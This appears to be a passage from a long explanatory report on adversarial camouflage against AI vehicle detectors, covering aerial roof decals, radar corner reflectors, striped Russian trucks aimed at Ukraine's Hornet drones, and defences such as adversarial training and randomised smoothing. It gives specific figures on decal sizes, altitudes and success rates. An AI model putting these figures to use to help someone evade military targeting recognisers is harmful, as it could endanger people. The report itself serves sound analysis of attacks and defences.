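On ground-level photographs, the camouflage was clearly less effective against unknown detectors but still cut their scores by more than half. Existing patches reduced scores far less. When the team tried two of them on the aerial photographs, Faster R-CNN still had an AP of 89 with one and 97 with the other.

The method may work less well on a real painted vehicle. The generator produces a new paint scheme for every photograph, while a real vehicle has one scheme that must work from every side. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. Some of the effect may also be ordinary camouflage, which would make the car harder for anyone to find. General-purpose AI models that can describe images, which the team had not attacked, correctly identified whether a vehicle was present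 in 96% of the aerial photographs before the repainting and 11% after it. The main comparisons are with unaltered vehicles, so they can't separate the effect of blending in from the effect of the calculated part of the pattern.

For a physical test, the team 3D-printed small models of cars and scenes, projected the camouflage onto them and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence dropped clearly, but the main text gives no success rate. Because the camouflage was projected, the test did not show whether paint could reproduce the colours.

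### Vehicles seen from the air

Attack patterns are harder to make work against aerial cameras, because each vehicle covers few pixels and the pattern on it covers even fewer. Den Hollander and colleagues reported in 2020 that patches for hiding vehicles from aerial detectors became less effective with distance.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare a patterned sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with patterned paper strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground along three sides of the car. The detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and the attacker knew its parameters. The outdoor footage shows three full-size cars, filmed on a side street from about 40 metres up and in a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. The caption of the outdoor results table cites a 2022 paper by Du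 and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that paper.

The table shows how much of the detector's normal confidence remained. The digital and outdoor figures use slightly different averages, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Pattern | Confidence left, digital test | Confidence left, outdoors at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, on the roof | 27% | 20–34% |
| Calculated, around the car | 14% | 43–75% |
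| Random, on the roof | 71% | no figure |
| Random, around the car | 79% | no figure |

The strips worked better than the roof sheet on a screen but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground must be in an exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes in camera angle weaken their effect, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. The roof sheet lost little of its effect outdoors. At 60 metres its effect was less consistent, with 21%, 51% and 75% of the confidence remaining in three combinations of car and lighting.

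These figures don't measure how often the detector missed a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a pattern that leaves 34% of its confidence lowers the score to about 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would discard that detection, but the threshold of 0.12 that the developers in *SAFARI* chose would keep it. A larger gap is that no random sheet was tested outdoors, because in the digital test a random sheet on the roof was enough to cut the AP from 56 to 20, and the calculated one cut it to 6.

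The choice of measure can reverse a result. Woo and Lee also calculated patches with simulated rain, fog and snow. They conclude that this did not help, because these patches lowered the detector's confidence less than patches calculated without simulated weather. But in all six of their comparisons, the patches calculated with simulated weather lowered average precision (AP) more.

### Printable decals and the limit on their success

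In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied flat decals for vehicle roofs and built three physical limits into the calculation: the colours a printer can reproduce, the size of decal a roof can hold, and the detail a distant camera can capture. Their main decals were 2 metres square. At the resolution they assumed, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image and detail smaller than a pixel blurs away.

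To find out which colours the printer could produce, they printed a chart of 216 coloured squares, scanned it and measured the colours. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then calculated two decals with identical settings except for the palette. One decal could use only the measured colours, while the other used evenly spaced screen colours, many of which the printer could not match.

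The main test used 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups in a simulated city, none of which had been used to calculate the decals. The virtual camera was 19 to 63 metres up, and its angle ranged from straight down to 70 degrees off vertical. The researchers tested eleven models: four detectors, which draw boxes around objects; six segmentation models, which label every pixel; and one segmentation model that looks for whatever the user describes in words. The attacker knew the parameters of two of them, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet. The researchers also tested every model with an ordinary decal of the same size.

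Over three repeated calculations, limiting a decal to printable colours made it more effective against three of the six ordinary segmentation models. SegFormer-B0 missed 14.7% of the vehicles it could normally locate when they carried the printable decal, and 10.6% when they carried the unrestricted one. The printable decal was weaker against the model that takes descriptions and against two of the four detectors. In the remaining comparisons, the results were too close to show which decal was stronger.

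The researchers calculated eleven more decals to find out why, but neither the saturation nor the number of colours explained the difference. Three random palettes that matched the measured one in number of colours, lightness and saturation, but not in hue, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The particular hues seem to matter, which fits the Fraunhofer result on swapped palettes, but nobody has explained why these hues work. Other limits weakened the attack more. With a smaller, 1.2-metre decal, imposing all limits on detail, colour and design together cut the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

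The decals had almost no effect on detectors. The four detectors missed 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles with a calculated decal and 1.1% to 4.9% with an ordinary one. The calculated pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the miss rate of any detector, including RetinaNet, which it was designed to attack. A researcher who reported only the results for the calculated decal would have credited the pattern with many misses that an ordinary decal could also cause.

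Distance reduced the effect sharply. For SegFormer-B0, with the camera looking almost straight down, the printable decal's success rate fell as follows.

| Height of the camera | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Each row covers only 55 to 68 views. The decal's success also depended on the viewing angle. Across all heights, it succeeded in 29% of views within 10 degrees of vertical, 7% of those between 30 and 40 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference.

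Another test helps explain why published pictures of such attacks can look so impressive. The researchers calculated a separate decal for each of 24 images, in any colours. These decals erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single decal that had to work on every vehicle from every height erased only 6.5% outside its own area, or 3% if it also had to be printable. An opponent who can't choose exactly when and from what angle the picture is taken needs the single decal.

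Finally, the researchers printed the decal at reduced size, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed each with and without it. Halving both an object's size and its distance leaves its image unchanged, so they could calculate the full-scale height each photograph corresponded to. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of heights in the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

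Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)^21. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The decal failed all 21 times it was tested, so its success rate is at most 13.3%, with 95% confidence. The researchers compare this limit with a simulated success rate of 12.1% for near-overhead views. The test cannot rule out that rate, because a decal that worked 12.1% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of failing 21 times in a row.

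Even this limit may be too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one attempt, the limit rises to about 35%. The decal succeeded once, in a close-up that corresponded to a height below the simulated range, which agrees with the trend in the table. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. They estimate that distinguishing a 12% success rate from zero would take about a hundred usable pairs.

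### Thermal and radar images

There is much less evidence for other sensors. A thermal camera records heat, so an attack pattern has to change how warm the surface appears. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, Zhu and colleagues did this in 2022 with clothing made of aerogel, an insulating material, in a pattern that resembled a QR code. The clothing deceived thermal detectors even while the wearers moved. The infrared attack by van Lier and colleagues was purely digital. Their overlays transferred poorly between visible light and infrared, so a soldier hiding from both kinds of camera would probably need clothing that combines a visible pattern with a thermal one.

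Radar doesn't detect printed colours either. The main test with radar is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. They studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path, and corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send back a very strong echo. In a simulation, they added the echo of a reflector about 30 centimetres wide to the centre of each military vehicle in a set of radar images. The detector's AP fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

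Retraining on images with reflectors was an easy defence and brought the detector back to an AP of 56. The reflectors also produce bright spots that older software can find without machine learning, so they may draw attention to the vehicle they are supposed to hide. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could blot out a scene completely. An opponent with a transmitter could also send false echoes to the radar, but that would deceive a human analyst as well and does not depend on a weakness in the recogniser.

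### RAND's case that such attacks are impractical

The radar test was part of Zhang and colleagues' wider argument that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out and simpler methods often work better. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and people review whatever the software finds.

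They assumed that the attacker could not get into the other side's computer network and therefore had to change the object itself. They point out that an attacker who could alter images on the network could also do more destructive things. In the camera test, however, they let the attacker know everything about the models, to give the attack its best chance.

In that test, a drone filmed a Jeep driving through high desert and dense foliage, at altitudes from 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with printed patches on the vehicle or on the ground. The researchers used three versions of Faster R-CNN, each trained on different overhead images. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches worked only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the models detected the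 Jeep again. Even at 100 feet, the patches in the published examples only caused the software to detect the Jeep as two objects instead of one. That makes the detection inaccurate, but it might still give a weapon something to aim at.

Zhang and colleagues infer that patterns against high-flying aircraft might have to be as large as a football field, which would limit them to stationary targets. They also argue that if a pattern works in 99% of video frames, the recogniser still detects the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred. At 30 frames per second, that is once every 3.3 seconds, which could be enough to track it. They recommend running models at several image scales and combining different sensors, since a printed patch would not fool a radar.

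Later work supports the finding about distance. Shrestha and colleagues used different models and a different pattern in their simulation, and success collapsed at almost the same height, around 30 metres. Their printed decals also failed. They cite two other studies in support, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. One is a 2022 paper by Hartnett and four colleagues, all of whom also worked on the RAND report. The other is by Woo and Lee, who conclude that patches do carry over to real aerial footage.

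Woo and Lee's outdoor figures are the best evidence against RAND's position. Zhang and colleagues thought it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry a patch on its roof, but a sheet of paper that fits on a car roof removed most of the detector's confidence at 40 metres while the cars were moving. This weakens RAND's claim but doesn't refute it, because the attacker again had full knowledge of the detector and the result is a drop in confidence rather than a count of missed cars.

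Altitude alone is also a poor guide to whether a pattern will work, because the effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers. A telephoto lens can give a high aircraft the same picture as a cheap drone flying low. The recogniser needs fewer pixels to find an object than the pattern needs to fool it, since it could still find the Jeep after the pattern had blurred. Patterns therefore have some chance of working against cameras that view the object in close-up, but little against cameras that search wide areas. The small attack drones now in use do eventually come close, but at 20 metres per second, the speed of the Scaleout test flight, a drone covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds and has probably locked on by then.

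The calculation about frames assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, one frame looks much like the next. A pattern that works from a given angle may keep working while the camera stays at that angle, then fail for several seconds when the drone turns.

RAND's claim that the attacker needs a great deal of knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simple classifier of small photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything, and to 18% when the attacker had neither the training data nor the model's design. Either result would make a recogniser too inaccurate to use. The researchers suspect that the simple data made guessing easy, but the 2026 studies of clothing and vehicle camouflage also found strong effects on unknown models, at least on a screen.

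The claim that crude methods often work better is more persuasive. In a test on software that identifies speakers by voice, adding carefully calculated noise reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10% reduced it to 32%. The noise was designed to fool speech transcription, however, so the comparison somewhat favours the crude method. For cameras, the equivalent is hiding the object behind a net or a tree, which requires no knowledge of the recogniser.

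The RAND study deliberately left out decoys, so its conclusion covers only false negatives and is not evidence that false positives are hard to cause.

### What nobody has tested

The outdoor tests all tried to hide something, so they also leave open whether a pattern can cause a specific false alarm. The turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle remains one of the few physical objects designed to do this. This evidence doesn't show whether a pattern on a civilian car could make a drone's detector report a tank.

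None of the studies tried to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the results. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier movement. An opponent who can make one sensor's output unstable might cause a similar failure without deceiving the others.

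These studies paid little attention to movement. The simulated city had no motion blur, and the toy vehicles stood still. In Woo and Lee's street-level outdoor results, the detector retained 29% to 34% of its confidence with the roof sheet on moving cars and 20% to 29% with it on parked cars, so movement made the sheet somewhat less effective. Most of the studies scored each frame separately, but many weapons follow a target from frame to frame and could keep tracking it through a short gap in detection. None of the studies tested a pattern after leaving it outdoors for a month.

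The largest unknown is how well these attacks would work on military models. Every study here attacked public detectors or versions of them that the researchers had trained, and some of those designs are several years old. Military recognisers may be more resistant, because their developers expect adversaries, or less resistant, because they are trained on far fewer images. Zhang and colleagues report that they could not reproduce some published attacks, and they suspect that the attacks' inventors had picked favourable examples. They recommend that the Pentagon measure how often attacks succeed on the models it uses.

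## Deceiving recognition software in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes began to circulate. The paint was probably an attempt to deceive the recognition software that Ukrainian drones were using to hunt such trucks far behind the front. This makes the stripes a rare public example of an evasion attack on a recogniser in military use, although neither side has published measurements of how well they worked.

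### The striped trucks and the Hornet drone

*Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (Libertad Digital, 2026) reproduces a social media post of 29 May that shows a striped KamAZ truck and names the American-made Hornet as the drone the paint reportedly targets. By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had described two makes of heavy truck, KamAZ and Ural, and two patterns. One pattern had roughly straight stripes, like a zebra's, and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck's outer surface, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and course.

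The claim that the stripes are meant to counter drones comes from pro-Russian bloggers, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The timing supports this claim. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* reports on footage of a Hornet with automated targeting hitting Russian trucks. The footage was published on 13 April, about six weeks before the first sightings of stripes. In May alone, a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*.

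In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) uses media reports and Russian studies of wreckage to explain how the drone works. It usually flies along supply roads at altitudes of up to 200 metres, with one daytime camera facing forward and another facing down. The software finds objects and shows the operator what type each one appears to be. The operator picks a target, and the drone locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and dives by itself. At its top diving speed of 200 km/h, it covers that distance in five to nine seconds. Most jammers on vehicles are useless after lock-on because the drone no longer needs a radio signal.

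| Stage | Who or what does the work | Possible effect of stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Software marks objects on the operator's screen | The software may leave the truck unmarked |
| Choice of target | The operator | The truck is easier to notice |
| Final dive | Software follows the chosen object | Probably little |

The value of the stripes therefore depends on how much of the search the operator leaves to the software. An operator watching video from a single drone may notice a striped truck without a prompt. But the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reports that one person might oversee several Hornets at once. That person would depend much more on the prompts.

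Stripes would matter most if the drone chose its own targets, and accounts differ on whether it does. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) that the Hornet can select a truck without a connection to its pilot, but adds that the precise role of AI remains unclear. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. In September a defence source told the trade publication Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source also said that most of the strikes relied on AI for guidance and targeting, which is consistent with either account.

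### Patterns that need no access to the model

An Economist article, which Infobae published in Spanish, discusses the stripes painted on trucks alongside the plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The turtle's designers used the classifier's gradients to calculate its surface, whereas whoever painted the trucks only had to guess what was missing from the recogniser's training images.

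That guess is easy because the deployer can train only on pictures of trucks as they have looked so far, or as its developers imagine them, while the opponent decides how they will look next. A recogniser could have learned to identify Russian vehicles partly by their dark green paint and the letter "Z" that marks the invasion force, and stripes cover these up. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that such patterns could affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution.

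The linear model with 10,000 inputs shows why an uncalculated pattern can have a large effect, and also why the effect is unreliable. In that model, a tank scored +1, or a 73% probability, and random changes of 0.02 per input barely mattered. Paint can alter an input far more. Suppose white stripes brighten half of the inputs by 0.8, and their position has nothing to do with which inputs have positive or negative weights. The score typically changes by

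√5,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57

This may lower the probability to about 61% or raise it to about 83%, and someone painting random stripes, unlike someone who calculates a pattern, cannot control which. Random stripes should work somewhat better against a real detector than in this example, because training has raised the detector's scores for features that ordinary trucks share, and stripes remove some of those features.

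Stripes avoid the problem of transfer because they are absent from the training data of any model trained only on plain trucks. But the people painting them cannot check whether they work without a copy of the drone's software. Laboratory results for random patterns were too mixed to show how well such untested patterns work.

### Tyres, painted outlines and mannequins

Russia had altered the appearance of valuable equipment before. In August 2023, satellite images showed old tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. At the time, Ukraine was using missiles with infrared seekers, some of which compare what they detect with stored images. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared outline, but said the effect was unknown.

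A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tyres on wings as an example of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Libertad Digital reports that American officials confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. However, Moore's published remarks are about computer vision models in general and do not mention any missile missing its target. They support the idea that the method can work, but not that it saved any aircraft.

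Other measures can cause false positives. Russia painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and at a naval base somebody added a fake superstructure to the painted outline of a submarine. A missile that mistook one of these for its target would hit empty concrete. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (November 2026) described pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns that imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Shumlianskyi's report that some Hornets changed target and attacked infantry makes it plausible that the Hornets' software also recognises people, though a good mannequin would deceive a human operator too. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* (2026) notes that analysts have only assumed the mannequins' purpose, and UNN found no reliable data on their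 effect.

The same is true of some camouflage on ships. In August, one small warship of Russia's Baltic Fleet appeared with a wall and windows painted on it to resemble a house on the shore, according to Kiến Thức's *Tàu chiến Nga sơn ngụy trang thành tòa nhà*. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton thought the stripes and chequered patterns on other ships in the same port targeted both the software and operators watching poor-quality video. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) says that nobody has verified the effect in combat. The house disguise could be hard to counter, because a recogniser trained to label such façades as warships might also report real buildings in the port.

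Russian military trucks began to change from blue to orange in August. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, said in TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет* that the change might be an attempt to confuse AI, but that the Russians might also have run out of blue paint.

### Evidence that the stripes work

The photographs prove that Russian forces painted some trucks, but not that the paint protected them. Videos of successful strikes can't show whether it did, because they leave out every truck that both the software and the operator missed. A Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet with a success rate above 80%, but that is the rate for attacks, with no separate figure for detecting trucks.

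Even with good records of attacks, researchers would need about 80 attacks on plain trucks and 80 on striped ones to have a good chance of noticing a drop in the success rate from, say, 80% to 60%. The recordings from the drones would be better evidence. Ukraine could use any it has kept to compare how often the software marked striped and plain trucks at the same distance, but no such comparison is public.

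The remaining evidence is opinion from people with different knowledge and interests. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) that the paint will not prevent strikes in any way. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in discouraging the enemy. He could also be right even if the software often missed striped trucks, as long as operators found them by eye. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes also doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. That opinion is more telling because it goes against the blogger's own side, but it too is only a guess.

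Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises an objection from the Ukrainian publication Defense Express. Dazzle paint worked against people using optical instruments to estimate a ship's distance and movement, and recognition software does not depend on those measurements. This is correct, but it shows only that the stripes would have to work in some other way. De Cubber and Humphreys describe one, but they reason from how recognisers generally learn, and neither reports a test on the Hornet. De Cubber's prediction also depends on the patterns being missing from the drone's training data.

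### Thermal cameras and human operators

The common objection that paint makes no difference to thermal cameras probably does not apply to most of the Hornets flying when the stripes appeared, though it does apply to other drones and perhaps to later Hornets. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if a drone mainly used thermal imaging. But Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras on the Hornet and mentions a thermal one only as an experiment that Russian sources began to report in early spring 2026.

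Paint may also be partly visible to thermal cameras, because white paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green and the stripes may differ in temperature on a sunny day. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says the outcome depends partly on how a drone combines its sensors and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Tyres are thick and cover an aircraft's surface, so they can change how it looks to an infrared seeker as well as to an ordinary camera.

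Vivid stripes also make a truck easier for people to spot. Newdick argues that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Ukraine could train drones to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. On roads that soldiers share with civilians, the stripes would help an operator tell a military truck from a civilian one.

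Training a drone to look for stripes would create a different risk. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This would replace false negatives with false positives. De Cubber similarly says that the list of targets should be narrow, and that a model trained on military buses should not apply that label to school buses. A recogniser that detects trucks in almost any paint has less information for determining whose they are.

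### How long a pattern stays useful

Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. The side using the recogniser would have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles, but the opponent could then repaint the vehicles and make it retrain again. The swirling pattern appeared within days of the straight stripes, though nobody has shown that it was a response to retraining.

Moore had described this problem in 2024, saying that developers would spend a great deal of effort for very little gain if adapting a model to tyres took six months and the opponent put something else on the wings the next day. As a rough illustration of why update speed matters, suppose the opponent repaints its trucks every 90 days, each new design works immediately, and the deployer needs 14 days to update the recogniser. The recogniser is out of date for 14 of every 90 days, or about 16% of the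 time. If an update takes six months, the recogniser is always out of date.

The opponent also faces delays, because repainting a whole fleet takes time. If it paints a design on only ten trucks, the deployer gets few images to train on, but the rest of the fleet is unprotected. As the opponent paints more trucks, the design appears more often in new training data. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, suggests that a decoy may likewise work when a system first encounters it but fail once developers have trained the system on confirmed examples. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, presents this as a hypothesis.

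Brave1 has not said how quickly Ukraine updates its software. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were constantly testing new camouflage and Ukraine was constantly adapting, but would not give details. In July, a spokesman told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 offered no evidence for this, though it would have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. If the claim is right, the stripes may have worked for a few weeks and then stopped working, and a single average for the whole summer would hide that change.

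### What testers could have anticipated

The general method was public before the drones were used. Newspapers and specialist websites had shown the tyres in 2023, and Moore explained the weakness in September 2024. Shumlianskyi dates the Hornet's first use in Ukraine to spring 2025, while RFE/RL puts it a year later. Even if the earlier date is right, testers had about six months between Moore's remarks and the Hornet's first use. They also knew that vehicles in this war rarely kept their factory appearance. Russian crews had covered trucks with logs, and both armies had added cages, nets and spikes to their vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* had warned before the stripes appeared that people still had to modify and train such models for new environments.

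Testers could not have predicted the exact stripes, but it would have been enough to paint a few trucks in arbitrary high-contrast designs, film them from the Hornet's usual height and distance, and count how often the software marked them. Plain trucks filmed on the same road would serve as the control. This test requires no gradients or knowledge of what the opponent knows, and digital repainting could extend it to hundreds of designs. Adding painted outlines and dummies could measure false positives too.

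The results would have shown how far operators could trust the prompts when the enemy changed its paint, and whether the drone could safely search without an operator watching. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, declined to comment on its piloting system, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran such a test.

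## Training a recogniser to resist, and safeguards around it

If a recogniser misses many repainted trucks in testing, the deployer can train it on altered images, add software that removes suspicious patterns, or check its output against other evidence. Much of the research on these defences concerns small changes to image files, so the best-known figures are for attacks far subtler than repainting a truck.

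### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change δ in the allowed set S that most increases the loss L. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses parameters θ that keep the loss low even after that change.

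Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a common version of the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Improve each change in ten gradient steps of 2 brightness levels, keeping every pixel value within 8 levels of the original.
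3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the attacked images, while also keeping it accurate on the originals.
4. Move to the next batch and calculate new attacks, because the model has changed.

The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It also finds a strong change to the input that may not be the worst possible. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the developer therefore minimises a loss smaller than the true worst case, and the finished model has no guarantee against a better attack.

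The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on published models. An ordinary model labels none of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained gets 44% right, and the best model on the list, by Bartoldson and colleagues, gets 74%. Results are worse with more labels:

| Image collection | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
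|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8 levels | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 levels | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the last one may be too high because it was measured against only the standard attacks. The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, but Brau and colleagues still listed it as the best result in October 2026. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, so unlisted models may have slightly beaten the record. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, reports consistent improvements on all three collections.

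Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more computing will close the gap. They trained their best model on 300 million artificial images. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, no matter how large the model and training set are. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

Resistance also costs ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the opponent attacks. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100, where the average hardened model labels 32% of attacked images correctly. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong but does 17.5 points better on the rest. The two models make equally many errors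 when the opponent attacks a share q of the images:

17.5 × (1 − q) = 32 × q, so q ≈ 0.35

If the opponent attacks fewer than about 35% of the images, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall. For the best CIFAR-10 model, which is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary model on the leaderboard, the break-even point is about 1.5% of images. This calculation counts all errors equally, but an opponent would attack where errors do the most harm.

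All these figures are for attacks that change no pixel value by more than 4 or 8 levels. Patches and stripes go far beyond that limit, so a deployer can't use the figures to predict how well a model would withstand them. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on particular attacks can overfit a model to those types of attack.

Developers could include patches in the allowed set S, but this is difficult for object detectors. According to *IPG* (2025), a patch can appear in so many positions relative to the objects in an image that calculating a new one at every training step is impractical. Developers can still train on a fixed collection of patterns. The RAND team did this with radar reflectors and restored nearly all of the detector's accuracy, but the team knew which reflectors to expect.

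### Guarantees against small changes

After adversarial training, developers can show only that the attacks they tried failed. They can go further with a *certificate*, a guarantee calculated for a particular image that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's label. Brau and colleagues stress that a certified label is stable but not necessarily correct. If a model confidently labels a school bus as a tank, a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image will not change that label.

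A common way to obtain certificates is *randomised smoothing*, whose standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The guarantee covers any change up to the length

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values.

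The formula works because noise makes the vote change slowly. A change of length d can lower the winner's Φ⁻¹ value by at most d/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most d/σ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2d/σ and cannot close until d reaches R.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A patch on 2% of the image covers about 3,011 of them. If it alters each by 0.5, the length of the change is

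√3,011 × 0.5 ≈ 27

That is about 43 times the certified length. The certificate would cover a change of 0.5 in one of the 150,528 values, but not in two. A more decisive vote helps only a little, since probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 would raise R to about 1.9. Certifying the patch with the original probabilities would require noise of about 21, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any image unrecognisable.

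Smoothing is also slow. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence requires more copies. With 1,000 copies per image, a drone that processes 30 images per second would have to run its classifier 30,000 times per second. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a variant that removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, which makes the copies easier to recognise but adds another step.

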